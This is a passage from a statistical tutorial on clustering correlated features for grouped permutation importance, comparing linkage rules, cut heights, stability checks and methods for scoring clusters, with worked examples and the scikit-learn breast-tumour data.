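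$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0.7^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0.7^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0.05^2} = 0.808,$$

and their distance to D is the same. C and D merge next. The distance between the two pairs is then

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 0.808^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 0.808^2 - \tfrac{2}{4}\cdot 0.2^2} = 0.98.$$

The table shows all the merges under both rules.

| Merge | Average linkage | Ward linkage |
|---|---|---|
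| A with B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C with D | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A and B with C and D | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| E with the rest | 0.90 | 1.05 |

Single and complete linkage give the same heights as average linkage here, because all the distances between the pairs are equal. Under these three rules, any cut between 0.20 and 0.70 produces the clusters {A, B}, {C, D} and {E}. A Ward cut at 1 produces {A, B, C, D} and {E}, grouping features with a correlation of only 0.3. A reader might mistake this cut for the point where correlation reaches zero.

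### What Ward linkage assumes

Ward heights depend on the size of the clusters as well as on their correlation. If two clusters each contain $k$ near-identical features and are a distance $d$ apart, they join at a height of about $d\sqrt{k}$. Two clusters of 50 near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.8 between them join at 1.4, so a cut at 1 keeps them separate. Two single features can't join at a height above 1, since 1 − |ρ| never exceeds 1. A cut at 1 therefore leaves at most one feature on its own, however many unrelated features the data contain. Features that are all nearly uncorrelated join at heights close to 1, often just below it, and can end up in one large cluster.

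Ward's method also assumes that the distances are Euclidean, meaning that the features could be placed as points in space with exactly those distances between them. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (Murtagh and Legendre, 2011) explains that the method minimises the growth of the squared distances from points to their cluster centres, which exist only if the features can be represented as points. SciPy's documentation warns that the result is incorrect for other distances and that users must check this themselves. The distance 1 − |ρ| is not always Euclidean, since it can violate even the triangle inequality.

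In the five-feature example, the distances happen to match those between points in space, so the merge at 0.98 is a correct Ward result. Even with a better distance, √(1 − |ρ|), the merge height doesn't set a limit on correlation. Ward linkage then joins E to C and D at 1.06, before A and B join them at 1.13, even though E is less correlated with C and D than A and B are. E joins first because adding a single feature increases the spread less than adding a pair does.

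Analysts can build a valid Ward tree from √(1 − ρ²) because it is a Euclidean distance. *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) recounts a 1966 result of Gower's that √(1 − s) is Euclidean when the matrix of similarities $s$ is positive semi-definite. Every correlation matrix from complete data has this property, and squaring its entries preserves it, but taking their absolute values can destroy it. For example, suppose four features form a ring in which the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71, and opposite features are uncorrelated. Then √(1 − |ρ|) satisfies the triangle inequality but isn't Euclidean.

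Murtagh and Legendre found that two R functions for "Ward" linkage produced different trees from the same distances because one of them needed squared distances as input. R's main clustering function now offers both versions, as "ward.D" and "ward.D2", and "ward.D2" matches SciPy's formula. For permutation importance, complete or average linkage avoids all these complications. An analyst who has a reason to prefer Ward should at least list the weakest correlation within each cluster, which would reveal the 0.3 in the example.

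### Choosing the cut height

Cutting by eye means looking for a long vertical gap in the dendrogram, a range of heights without merges. The average-linkage tree of the five features has one between 0.20 and 0.70. Real data often have no such gap. Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025) analysed brain scans in which the correlations between 116 regions ranged from 0.32 to 0.94. In *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction*, they write that the choice of clustering scheme "has a critical impact yet has no obvious solution". Their method avoids a single cut by testing every node of the tree.

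A correlation limit is easier to justify and to report. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (Chamma, Thirion and Engemann, 2023) cites evidence that correlations above 0.8 are hard to handle, at least for linear models. For forests, a somewhat lower limit may be better, because at a correlation of 0.7 shuffling already gives 10% of rows a gap between the two features that real rows almost never show. A limit of 0.7 or 0.8 is a reasonable start, and repeating the analysis with limits 0.1 higher and lower shows which clusters depend on the choice of limit.

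Quality indices choose the number of clusters automatically. Chen and colleagues use the Calinski-Harabasz index, which for $N$ objects in $k$ clusters is

$$\frac{SS_B}{SS_W} \cdot \frac{N-k}{k-1},$$

where $SS_B$ is the spread between clusters and $SS_W$ the spread within them. Higher is better. For the five features, with √(1 − |ρ|) as the distance and Ward linkage, the index is 2.8 for two clusters, 9.6 for three and 17.4 for four. It therefore favours leaving C and D apart despite their correlation of −0.80, because A and B are so similar that a cluster containing only those two has almost no spread. The index measures how compact the clusters are, which is a different matter from whether one feature can replace another in a model. It also can't recommend leaving every feature on its own, since it is undefined for $k = N$.

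The number of clusters can also depend on the model being explained. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) examines a language model that grades essays. It groups text features into three to ten clusters by Ward linkage, averages the features in each cluster, and uses the averages to predict the model's grades. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which adding more hardly improves the prediction. This ensures that the clusters retain what the model uses, but it also makes the grouping depend on one model's output, and another model trained on the same data might get different clusters. The training-rows rule is more important here than in ordinary clustering because predictions affect the choice of clusters.

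### Chains of features

Features measured at successive times or places often form chains, in which neighbours are almost identical but distant members are only weakly correlated. Suppose the correlation between hourly temperatures is 0.95 for consecutive hours and is multiplied by 0.95 for each further hour. The first and last of 48 hourly temperatures then have a correlation of only 0.09. Single linkage with a correlation threshold of 0.9 still puts all 48 in one cluster, because each temperature's correlation with the next is above the threshold.

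The same happens with methods that look different but are equivalent to single linkage. *TangledFeatures* (2025), which selects among distances between atoms in a molecule, links strongly correlated features in a graph and treats each connected component as a cluster. One feature then represents each cluster, even if it is many links away from some of the other features in it.

Complete linkage with a correlation limit of 0.8 breaks the chain into runs of at most five hours, since the correlation between the first and last hours is 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 in a five-hour run and 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 in a six-hour run. The boundaries between runs are arbitrary. They can separate neighbouring hours with a correlation of 0.95, and their positions depend on small sampling differences or, if distances are exactly equal, on the software. According to SciPy's documentation, its choice between tied pairs may differ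 from MATLAB's.

Rubattu, Maroni and Corani (2023), in *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting*, clustered 192 such features for a forecasting competition. The features were the mean, median, minimum and maximum temperature across weather stations, each at lags of 1 to 48 hours. Using Spearman correlations and a tight cut at 0.1, they got 36 clusters. Most of the clusters they list cover two neighbouring hours, such as the mean, median and minimum temperature one and two hours earlier. One combines the maximum temperatures from 1, 2, 25 and 26 hours earlier, which are similar because they fall at the same time of day. A chain has no natural boundaries, so a cut can at best make the clusters small enough to describe in a few words.

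### Features determined by several others

Pairwise correlations can't show that several features jointly determine another. Fuchs and Wang give the example of two independent features $X_1$ and $X_2$ and their sum $X_3$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have equal variance, each has a correlation of 0.71 with $X_3$. Together they determine $X_3$ completely, but single, average and complete linkage all place it at a positive distance from the pair, because these rules combine only pairwise distances. The relation is harder to detect when the sum has more terms. The sum of ten independent features with equal variance has a correlation of 0.32 with each of them, far below any usual correlation cutoff.

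Datasets often include features that can be computed exactly from several others. For example, a wheat kernel's compactness follows from its area and perimeter, and a total follows from its components. Shuffling the total by itself creates rows where the components no longer add up to it, and clustering by pairwise correlation doesn't prevent this.

The analyst can find these cases by predicting each feature from all the others on the training rows. An $R^2$ close to 1 for a feature with no close neighbors in the tree suggests that it depends on several others jointly. Linear regression is enough to detect sums, but ratios and products may need a random forest.

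Fuchs and Wang instead base the distance between clusters on how well one whole group of features predicts another. $X_1$ and $X_3$ might merge first. Together they determine $X_2 = X_3 - X_1$, so its distance to their cluster is zero and it joins as well. This captures the redundancy but creates a cluster with two independent features, and a single score for the cluster doesn't show how important each one is. Removing the derived feature before training is often simpler if the analyst knows how it was derived.

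### Testing the clusters by resampling

A sample correlation near the limit can fall on either side of it by chance. In 100 rows of normal data, a sample correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.79, and even in 1,000 rows it runs from 0.67 to 0.73. In samples of 50 rows, the correlation between C and D from the five-feature example would fall below a limit of 0.7 about 6% of the time and below a limit of 0.8 about half the time.

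To see how much the clusters depend on the sample, the analyst draws training rows with replacement, rebuilds the tree, cuts it by the same rule, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. Chavent and colleagues compare each new grouping with the original using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of features are together in both groupings or separate in both. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. For the ten decathlon events, average agreement over 40 such samples was highest with five clusters, but they chose three because a single underlying dimension was then enough to summarise each cluster.

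The index describes the grouping as a whole, so it can hide one unstable cluster among many stable ones. Chen and colleagues check each cluster separately by finding its closest match in every resampled grouping and computing the Jaccard similarity, the number of members the two share divided by the number that belong to either. They call a cluster "dissolved" if this similarity is below 0.5. This rule is too lenient for small clusters of features. When A and B separate completely, the best match for {A, B} is {A} alone, with a similarity of exactly 0.5, so the pair still counts as intact. For pairs and triples, it is better to record how often any two features fall in the same cluster. A pair that stays together in 95 of 100 samples is safe to treat as a unit, but the analyst should report a pair that stays together in only 55 as borderline.

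A rare category may be absent from a resampled table. Its indicator column is then constant, so its correlation with any other column is undefined, and Chavent and colleagues warn that their software may stop with an error. Merging rare categories beforehand avoids this.

Resampling detects only sampling error. A Ward cut may merge {A, B} with {C, D} in nearly every sample, and a long chain under single linkage can be just as stable.

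### Grouping by subject knowledge

Chamma and colleagues distinguish data-driven grouping, which uses clustering, from knowledge-driven grouping, which uses what the features mean. A doctor might group blood measurements by organ, and an estate agent might put floor area, number of rooms and number of bathrooms under "size". Knowledge-driven groups don't change with the sample, they have names that readers understand, and they can keep indicator columns and derived quantities together when correlations don't.

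Groups based on meaning don't always match the correlations between features. If "size" includes garden size, which has little correlation with floor area, one score will cover two separate kinds of information. The price of the neighbouring house might be under "location" but strongly correlated with floor area. In that case, shuffling either group still produces unrealistic rows, and the two groups still divide importance between them. A table of the strongest correlation between each pair of groups shows where this happens.

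The two approaches combine well. One can first group the features that belong together by construction, as Saveliev and colleagues do with the four indicators, and then cluster the rest. Known groups are also useful for testing a clustering method. Fuchs and Wang took three temperature and three rainfall variables from 1,862 places around the world and checked whether their distance measures would separate temperature from rainfall. Some versions linked the variables in a chain instead, so they recommended others.

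Grouping of either kind reduces detail. Paillard and colleagues note that it makes real effects easier to detect, but that false findings are then controlled only at the group level, so a significant result for "size" doesn't establish that the number of bathrooms matters. An analyst who needs to know about bathrooms has to use small groups and accept less certain results. Groups based on subject knowledge are better when studies have to be comparable, because clusters computed separately in each dataset will rarely have exactly the same members.

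## Scoring and ranking the clusters

The table lists five ways to score the clusters once they are fixed, along with what each method measures and how many extra models it requires.

| Method | Question | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole cluster in the existing model | How much does this model rely on the cluster? | None |
| Keep one representative of each cluster and retrain | Which clusters matter if only one feature from each is available? | One |
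| Replace each cluster by a summary and retrain | How useful is what the cluster's features have in common? | One |
| Remove the cluster and retrain | How much accuracy would be lost without the cluster? | One per cluster |
| Remove a feature's correlated partners, then train with and without the feature | How useful is the feature when nothing can stand in for it? | Two per feature |

### Shuffling a cluster jointly

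Joint permutation importance is the rise in loss when the analyst shuffles all features of a cluster together, using the same random order for every column. In the house data, each house then gets both the floor area and the number of rooms of some other house, so no one-room flat ends up with nine rooms. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, proposed the measure for forests. Au and colleagues define it for any model and loss. For a group of features $G$, it is

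$$\mathrm{PI}_G = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(\tilde{X}_G, X_{-G})\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(X)\big)\big],$$

where $X_{-G}$ stands for the features outside the group and $\tilde{X}_G$ is a copy of the whole group that is independent of the target and of $X_{-G}$.

Under squared error, the score has a simple form if the group's effect adds to that of the other features:

$$Y = f_G(X_G) + f_{-G}(X_{-G}) + \varepsilon,$$

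where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the values of the features. Suppose the model has learned this relation exactly. The joint shuffle then changes only the term $f_G$, so the earlier one-feature calculation applies with $f_G(X_G)$ in place of $aX$ and gives

$$\mathrm{PI}_G = 2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(f_G(X_G)\big).$$

Only the split between the group and the rest has to be additive. Inside the group, the features can interact in any way.

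If $f_G$ is a weighted sum with coefficients $\alpha_j$, the variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{PI}_G = \sum_{j \in G} \mathrm{PI}_j + 4\sum_{j<k} \alpha_j\alpha_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k).$$

The joint score equals the sum of the single scores only if the covariance part is zero, as it is for independent features. In the three-feature example, the single scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ add up to 0.54 and the covariance part adds 0.49, so the pair scores 1.03. $X_3$ ranked first among the single features, but its score is still 0.72, so it now ranks below the pair.

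The difference grows with the size of the cluster. For $m$ features that all have a correlation of $c$ with each other and $\tau$ with the target, the joint score is

$$\mathrm{PI}_G = \frac{2m\tau^2}{1 - c + mc}.$$

With ten features, $c = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.7$, each feature scores 0.012 and the ten together score 1.08, about 90 times as much. With more features of the same kind, the joint score levels off just below 1.09.

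A common programming mistake is to shuffle each column of the cluster in its own random order. This breaks the correlations within the cluster, and the score becomes $\mathrm{Var}(f_G)$ plus half the sum of the single scores. The pair would then score 0.79, barely above $X_3$, instead of 1.03.

Gregorutti and colleagues compared joint scores with sums of single scores in forests, using groups of up to 16 features. When the features were independent and their effects additive, the two agreed. When the features had mutual correlations of 0.9, the joint score rose as the group grew, while the sum of the single scores fell. In another experiment only one feature in a correlated group mattered. The joint score stayed the same from 2 features to 16, but the single scores added up to clearly more, because the forests also gave importance to the irrelevant partners. (The covariances listed for this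 experiment can't all hold at once, so the actual design was probably one where only the first feature had a coefficient.)

Joint shuffling preserves the links inside a cluster but breaks those between clusters. If two clusters carry the same information, the importance is split between them, just as it would be between two features. Another experiment by Gregorutti and colleagues shows this with curves, each described by a group of coefficients that were scored together. Four independent curves affected the target, with weights of 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2.5. The first two also had ten noisy copies each, and they and their copies all scored far below the two weaker curves. Putting each curve in one cluster with its copies would have avoided this. When the scores were recomputed after each removal, the model came close to its lowest error with about five curves, compared with twelve when the scores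 were computed only once.

Grouping doesn't always change a ranking. In the same paper, forests predicted landing distance from 23 flight parameters recorded on 1,868 flights. Merging the left and right elevators, and two pairs of engine-speed readings, did not change the order. Gregorutti and colleagues conclude that the correlations in these data were too weak to affect the scores.

### Joint scores in forecasting and finance

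Rubattu and colleagues used joint shuffling to select features for their electricity forecasts. They shuffled each cluster 100 times and measured the rise in error on three years of held-out data. They kept a cluster only if its average score was more than three standard deviations above zero. When they repeated this selection after adding each batch of features, the average percentage error of the hourly forecasts was 3.09%, compared with 3.24% without selection. The gain is small and probably somewhat overstated, because they used the same three years to choose the clusters and to measure the error.

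Rubattu and colleagues credit similar earlier work in finance, where the division of importance among correlated features is called the substitution effect. In *Machine Learning for Asset Managers*, López de Prado (2020) looks for methods that are robust to it. According to an article on MQL5, a website for developers of trading software, the book computes importance for clusters of similar features instead of single columns. The correlation matrix needs cleaning first, according to the same article. "Denoising" removes the part of the correlations that is probably sampling error, and "detoning" removes a component common to all features, which would otherwise make unrelated features look similar.

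### Opposite effects within a cluster

A cluster can also score lower than each of its features. Suppose $f = X_1 - X_2$, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Each feature has a coefficient of size 1 and scores 2. Their difference has a variance of $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$, so the joint score is 0.4. An independent feature with a score of 0.72 would rank below both features but above their cluster.

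Both results are correct. The model reacts strongly to either feature when the other stays fixed, and shuffling one feature alone creates large gaps between the two that almost never occur in real rows. In real rows their effects nearly cancel, so the pair changes the predictions very little. Last year's and this year's income might form such a pair in a model that depends on the change in income.

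In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) study models that add up one curve per feature, plus terms for pairs of features. They score a group by the average absolute size of its summed contribution to the prediction. Features in a group can have opposing effects. In their medical example, older patients have a higher risk but usually take more medication, which lowers the risk. In a simulation with two features, the outcome was 1 when the first was larger than the second. The pair scored slightly higher than either feature when the two were independent, but lower than either when they were strongly correlated.

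This measure doesn't use the target, so it can't show whether the group's contribution improves the predictions. A group's score also can't exceed the sum of its members' scores, whereas the joint permutation score of the pair in the three-feature example is almost twice that sum. Even so, Bosschieter and colleagues found groups of weak features at the top of the ranking in two real datasets. In data on depressive symptoms from 521 adolescents, the most important group was life events and trauma, although only five of its features were among the top 20. Joint permutation also placed this group in the top two. In data on 105,336 hip replacements, a group of community variables such as median income and internet access scored about eight times as high as race for predicting death within 90 days. The group also included the share of foreign-born residents, which is probably correlated with race,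 so some importance may be split between the two.

The single scores are worth computing alongside the joint score, since they take little compute and no retraining. If the joint score is lower than the highest single score in the cluster, this suggests that the cluster's features have opposite effects. In that case the cluster shouldn't be reduced to one feature.

### Dividing by the size of the cluster

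A cluster of ten features is more likely to contain something useful than a single feature is, so Gregorutti and colleagues also propose a rescaled score, the joint score divided by the number of features in the group. They argue that when two groups have equal scores, the smaller one is preferable because it gives a simpler model. For independent features with additive effects, the rescaled score is also the average of the features' individual scores. They describe the choice of divisor as heuristic and leave open whether a better one exists. Gregorutti's R package rescales the scores by default whenever the groups differ in size.

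For clusters of correlated features, this default undoes the benefit of clustering. The score of the pair in the three-feature example drops from 1.03 to 0.52, below the 0.72 of $X_3$, and the score of the cluster of ten drops from 1.08 to 0.11. Dividing by size lowers a cluster's score for containing several measurements of the same thing, which is the distortion that clustering is supposed to remove.

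Au and colleagues show a different problem with independent features. They simulated 2,000 rows with

$$Y = 2X_1 + 2X_3 + 2X_7 + \varepsilon,$$

where every feature is uniform between 0 and 1. The first group contains $X_1$ to $X_6$ and the second $X_7$ and $X_8$. The first group therefore has two useful features and the second has one. They trained a forest and used a grouped Shapley score, which averages what a group contributes over all combinations of the other groups. The first group scored about twice as high as the second. This agrees with the exact joint scores of 1.33 and 0.67. After division by size these become 0.22 and 0.33, and the order reverses, because the first group contains four useless features.

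Adding a pure-noise feature to a group doesn't change the group's expected joint score on held-out rows. Large groups usually score higher because they contain more information, and a ranking of information should show that.

Dividing a cluster's importance by its number of features makes sense when features cost money. If every blood test costs the same, importance per test is a rough measure of value for money. Dividing by the actual cost is more accurate, since one device may deliver ten measurements for the price of one.

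### Uneven correlation within clusters

Two clusters with the same coefficients can have different joint scores. If two features each have a variance of 1 and their coefficients are 4 and 6, their combined contribution has a variance of 52 when the features are independent and 100 when they are identical, because the two terms then always move together.

This matters for a simulation in which Au and colleagues conclude that no method recovers the true importance of the groups. They created four groups of ten features. Within a group, every feature copied the same underlying variable, except in a certain share of rows, where the value was mostly random. The first three groups affected the target through the same formula,

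$$Z = 3A^2 - 4B - 6C + 5dD,$$

where $A$ to $D$ are four of the group's features and the switch $d$ is 1 if the average of a fifth feature is positive and 0 otherwise. The target was the sum of the three $Z$ terms plus noise. The fourth group had no effect.

When all groups had the same internal correlation, the first three received about equal scores. Au and colleagues then altered 10% of the values in the first group, 30% in the second and 60% in the third, and the scores fell from the first group to the third. In random forests, the third group was on average less than half as important as the first by the permutation-based measures. The drop was smaller in support vector machines, which fit smooth functions. Au and colleagues treat the three groups as equally important because the groups have the same formulas.

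They are not, according to the formula $2\,\mathrm{Var}(f_G)$. The table gives the exact joint scores for both switch positions, assuming the altered rows are chosen independently for each feature.

| Group | Altered values | Correlation within the group | Joint score, $d = 0$ | Joint score, $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.87 | 216 | 95 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.64 | 180 | 110 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.33 | 135 | 121 |

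When the switch is off, $B$ and $C$ push the target in the same direction, so a higher correlation raises the group's score. When the switch is on, $D$ pushes the target in the opposite direction, so a higher correlation lowers the score. A drop in score from the first group to the third can therefore be correct even though the coefficients are equal.

The formula explains only part of the result. Even with the switch off in every group, the third group should score 62% of what the first does, but in the forests it scored less than half. The switch also varies between groups and repetitions, and whenever it is on in the first group, the third should score higher. Much of the drop must therefore come from the forests. Au and colleagues found that the trees most often made their first split on features from the first group, including features that had no effect on the target, and hardly ever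 used the third group's useful features. A strongly correlated group gives the algorithm many good candidates for the same split, while the useful features of a loosely correlated group have no close substitutes. Joint scoring corrects how importance is divided within a cluster, but it doesn't correct for a model that has learned one cluster better than another.

### Keeping a representative

An analyst who wants a smaller model can keep one feature from each cluster, retrain, and compute ordinary permutation importance. If the clusters are nearly independent, the kept features are too, and most of the problems with single-feature scores disappear. In the three-feature example, this gives the earlier smaller model, where $X_1$ scores 0.98 and $X_3$ scores 0.72, the same order as with joint shuffling.

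The slightly lower score reflects the information in $X_2$ that $X_1$ lacks. Under the assumptions of the example, a representative's score is twice the share of the target's variance that it explains alone, and a cluster's score is twice the share that its members explain together. The two scores are close in tight clusters. In the earlier example of ten features with mutual correlations of 0.5, the cluster explains 89% of the variance, while any one member alone explains only 49%. The representative's score would then greatly understate the cluster's importance, so the analyst should compare the smaller model's held-out loss with the full model's.

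The choice of representative can change the ranking. Suppose $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$ and 0.58 with the target, and everything else stays the same. The cluster scores 0.98 and ranks first if we keep $X_1$, but scores 0.67 and ranks below $X_3$, at 0.72, if we keep $X_2$. The joint score is 0.98 and doesn't depend on this choice.

The scikit-learn example on correlated features keeps whichever member of each cluster comes first in the table, so the ranking depends on column order. Rubattu and colleagues suggest choosing by a measure of how well each feature explains the target, or by expert advice. Choosing by such a measure usually gives the most accurate small model, but it uses the target, so it must be done on training rows only. When two members are almost equally good, the choice between them depends on chance. The member with the highest average correlation to the others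 is a more neutral choice, and the cheapest or most reliable measurement is often the best.

However the representatives are chosen, the report should list the cluster members each one replaces. Repeating the analysis with a different member of each large cluster is also worthwhile. If a cluster changes rank, the ranking depends on the choice of representative, and the analyst should say so.

### Summarising a cluster

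A summary avoids the choice by combining all members into one new feature. The usual summary is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the standardised features that captures as much of their variance as possible. For two positively correlated features, it is proportional to their average. In the three-feature example, the component scores 1.03 in a model trained on it and $X_3$. This equals the joint score because $X_1$ and $X_2$ have equal coefficients, so the model needs only their sum.

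Chavent, Lacaille and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Correlations in Random Forests*, use the score of each cluster's summary to score the original features. They group the features into a tree of clusters, replace each cluster with its first principal component, and train a forest on the components. They do this for every possible number of clusters and keep the number with the lowest out-of-bag error. Each original feature's score is its component's score multiplied by the squared correlation between the feature and the component.

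The test used linear data with 500 rows. Three independent features had coefficients of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Three other features had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and only the first had a nonzero coefficient, which was 1/2. The table shows average scores over 100 samples alongside the benchmark, which was the squared correlation with the target.

| Feature | Ordinary permutation | Through the summary | Squared correlation |
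|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, coefficient 1 | 0.690 | 0.802 | 0.56 |
| Independent, coefficient 2/3 | 0.269 | 0.311 | 0.24 |
| Independent, coefficient 1/3 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.06 |
| Block, coefficient 1/2 | 0.128 | 0.151 | 0.14 |
| Block, no coefficient | 0.061 | 0.151 | 0.11 |
| Block, no coefficient | 0.074 | 0.150 | 0.11 |

The summary raises the two features without coefficients clearly above the weakest independent feature, as the benchmark requires. It also gives all three members of the block nearly the same score, which Chavent and colleagues acknowledge as a shortcoming. This is acceptable for finding which features are related to the target, but the ordinary scores are better for finding the one feature with an effect of its own, because they at least rank it first in its block.

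In larger simulations with one block of 50 features related to the target and another of 50 pure noise features, the rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.81 for the new method and 0.69 for ordinary permutation. Without the noise block, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.75. The new method's advantage depends on the data and on using a benchmark in which a feature is important even if it only copies another.

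The first principal component is computed from the features alone, so it can miss information that predicts the target. If $Y = X_1 - X_2$ plus noise and the features have a correlation of 0.9, the first component is proportional to $X_1 + X_2$, which is uncorrelated with the target and scores zero. All the useful information is in the second component, which the summary discards. Retraining on $X_1$ alone as the representative gives a score of only 0.02, compared with a joint score of 0.4.

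### Removing a cluster and retraining

Joint shuffling gives the model wrong values for a cluster. To measure the loss without the cluster, the analyst has to remove it and retrain the model. In an additive model with independent clusters, retraining without a cluster raises the loss by $\mathrm{Var}(f_G)$, half the joint permutation score, so both methods give the same ranking. The methods differ when clusters share information, because a retrained model can get that information from the remaining clusters.

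Au and colleagues demonstrate this with three groups of ten features and 1,000 rows. The features in group 1 are noisy versions of a variable $U$, and group 2 is an almost exact copy of group 1. Group 3 contains noisy versions of an independent variable $V$. The target is $2U + V$ plus a little noise. Besides the methods already described, they tested two that measure how well a group predicts the target by itself. One shuffles everything except the group and compares the loss with the loss after shuffling everything. The other trains a model on the group alone and compares it with always predicting the mean.

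The table shows their results for a support vector machine. The last two columns show the results an ideal model would give if it recovered $U$ and $V$ exactly and took half of $2U$ from each of the first two groups.

| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Ideal, groups 1 and 2 | Ideal, group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the group | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 | 2 | 2 |
| Shuffle everything else | 6.04 | 5.90 | 1.76 | 6 | 2 |
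| Grouped Shapley score | 4.12 | 4.01 | 1.54 | 4 | 2 |
| Remove the group and retrain | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Train on the group alone | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 | 4 | 1 |

Without group 2, group 1 would have an ideal joint score of 8. Including group 2 reduces this to 2, the same as group 3's score, even though $U$ accounts for four times as much of the target's variance as $V$. The measured scores of about 2.6 are somewhat higher, probably because shuffling only one of two nearly identical groups forces the model to extrapolate.

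Removal gives each copy a score of about zero. That score is correct for removing one copy, since the other can replace it, but dropping both would lose most of the model's accuracy. Training on each copy alone shows that both are valuable but not that they are interchangeable, so an analyst needs both results.

Au and colleagues combine them in a stepwise search. It begins with the group that predicts best alone, then keeps adding the group that improves the model most, and stops when the gain is negligible. Over 100 random subsamples, the search chose group 1 first 46 times and group 2 first 54 times. It always chose group 3 second, which reduced the squared error from 1.2 to 0.2. It added the remaining copy in only 15 subsamples. This single procedure shows that an analyst needs group 3 and either group 1 or group 2.

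They recommend permutation when groups are almost uncorrelated, because it takes less compute, and retraining otherwise. With 20 clusters and ten-fold cross-validation, retraining without each cluster requires 200 models in addition to the ten trained on all features. This is feasible for most tabular data and takes far less compute than removing hundreds of features one at a time.

### Scoring a feature without its partners

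Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose scoring each feature individually by what it adds when its correlated partners are absent. In the three-feature example, with squared error in place of accuracy, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would each score 0.49 and $X_3$ would score 0.36. The scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ can't be added up because both include the information the two features share.

Zhou and colleagues define partners as features that are correlated among rows with the same target value. Two measurements that both differ between wheat varieties are correlated across the whole dataset, but if they vary independently within each variety, they are not substitutes, because each can correct errors made with the other. This definition uses the target, so the analyst has to find the partners on training rows.

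The first version of the proposal finds a separate set of partners for every feature. The second divides the features into clusters that don't overlap and treats the other members of a feature's cluster as its partners. In the wheat data, the second version grouped the length of the kernel's groove with kernel length, and kernel area with perimeter. Groove length is also correlated with area and perimeter, but the second version left these in the model, and groove length's score didn't rise. The first version removed them too, and the score rose substantially. Any clustering without overlaps has this weakness, since a feature can be correlated with members of several clusters.

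The second version's similarity measure also treats a strong negative correlation as a large distance, so it can put two features that carry the same information in different clusters.

Zhou and colleagues concede that their scores are slightly too high, because removing a feature's partners also removes information that the feature doesn't carry, which leaves a weaker model with more room to improve. They expect the effect to be negligible if that model is still reasonably accurate, but they don't measure it. They rely mostly on medical knowledge to argue that the corrected scores are better. For example, age, a known risk factor for heart disease, scored near zero in a heart disease dataset before the correction and higher after it. But age can add little to a prediction that already uses a patient's test results, so its low score may not have been an error. A simulation with known effects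 would be a stronger test.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the five methods on the pair $X_1$ and $X_2$, with squared error and exact models. The last column is for a target of $X_1 - X_2$ plus noise.

| Method | Pair in the three-feature example | $X_3$ | Pair with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint shuffle | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Representative | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| First principal component | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0 |
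| Removal of the cluster | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Each feature without its partner | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

All five methods rank the pair above $X_3$. When the two features have opposite effects, only shuffling them jointly and removing the whole cluster detect what the pair contributes, because only these two methods compare a model using both features with one that has lost both.

Joint shuffling is the best starting point. It needs no retraining, and it is the only one of the five methods that describes the model already in use, so an auditor should choose it. If the clusters are still strongly correlated with each other, its scores have the same problems as single-feature scores. The analyst can then merge clusters, retrain without each one, or use the conditional scores described later.

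Removing a whole cluster suits decisions about data collection, such as whether a hospital should keep paying for a scan. If the hospital wants to shorten a questionnaire, keeping one representative feature from each cluster is more useful, because the result is a smaller model that uses specific questions. Replacing a cluster with a summary works well when its features are noisy measurements of one quantity, such as readings from several thermometers in the same room, since averaging reduces the noise. But every feature must still be measured to compute the summary.

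Scoring each feature without its partners is helpful when a reader insists on ranking single features by how useful each would be alone. It is unsuitable for selecting several features at once, because near-duplicates all get high scores and the top of the list may repeat the same information many times.

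## Rankings before and after clustering on real data

The scikit-learn example that cuts a Ward tree at 1 uses real measurements of breast tumours. According to scikit-learn's *Toy datasets*, the data cover 569 tumours, 212 malignant and 357 benign, and each row summarises the cell nuclei visible in one image of a tissue sample. Ten properties of the nuclei, such as radius, texture and smoothness, are each given as a mean, a standard error and a "worst" value, which is the average of the three largest. Nine of the 30 resulting features come from radius, perimeter and area, which all measure size.

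### A forest in which no feature seems to matter

scikit-learn trains a forest of 100 trees on 426 tumours and tests it on the other 143. The forest classifies 97% of the test cases correctly, while always answering "benign" would be right about 63% of the time. Yet shuffling any one feature in the training rows lowers accuracy by at most 0.012, or about five of the 426 tumours. On the test rows, the changes look like chance.

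Some features must matter, because shuffling all 30 together would make the predictions unrelated to the diagnoses and reduce accuracy to about 53%. The single-feature scores leave much of this loss unaccounted for, since even 30 scores of 0.012 would add up to only 0.36.

The example then computes Spearman correlations, builds the tree with Ward linkage, cuts it at a height of 1 and keeps one feature from each cluster. A new forest trained on the kept features again classifies 97% of the test cases correctly. Finally, the example computes permutation scores for the kept features on the test rows.

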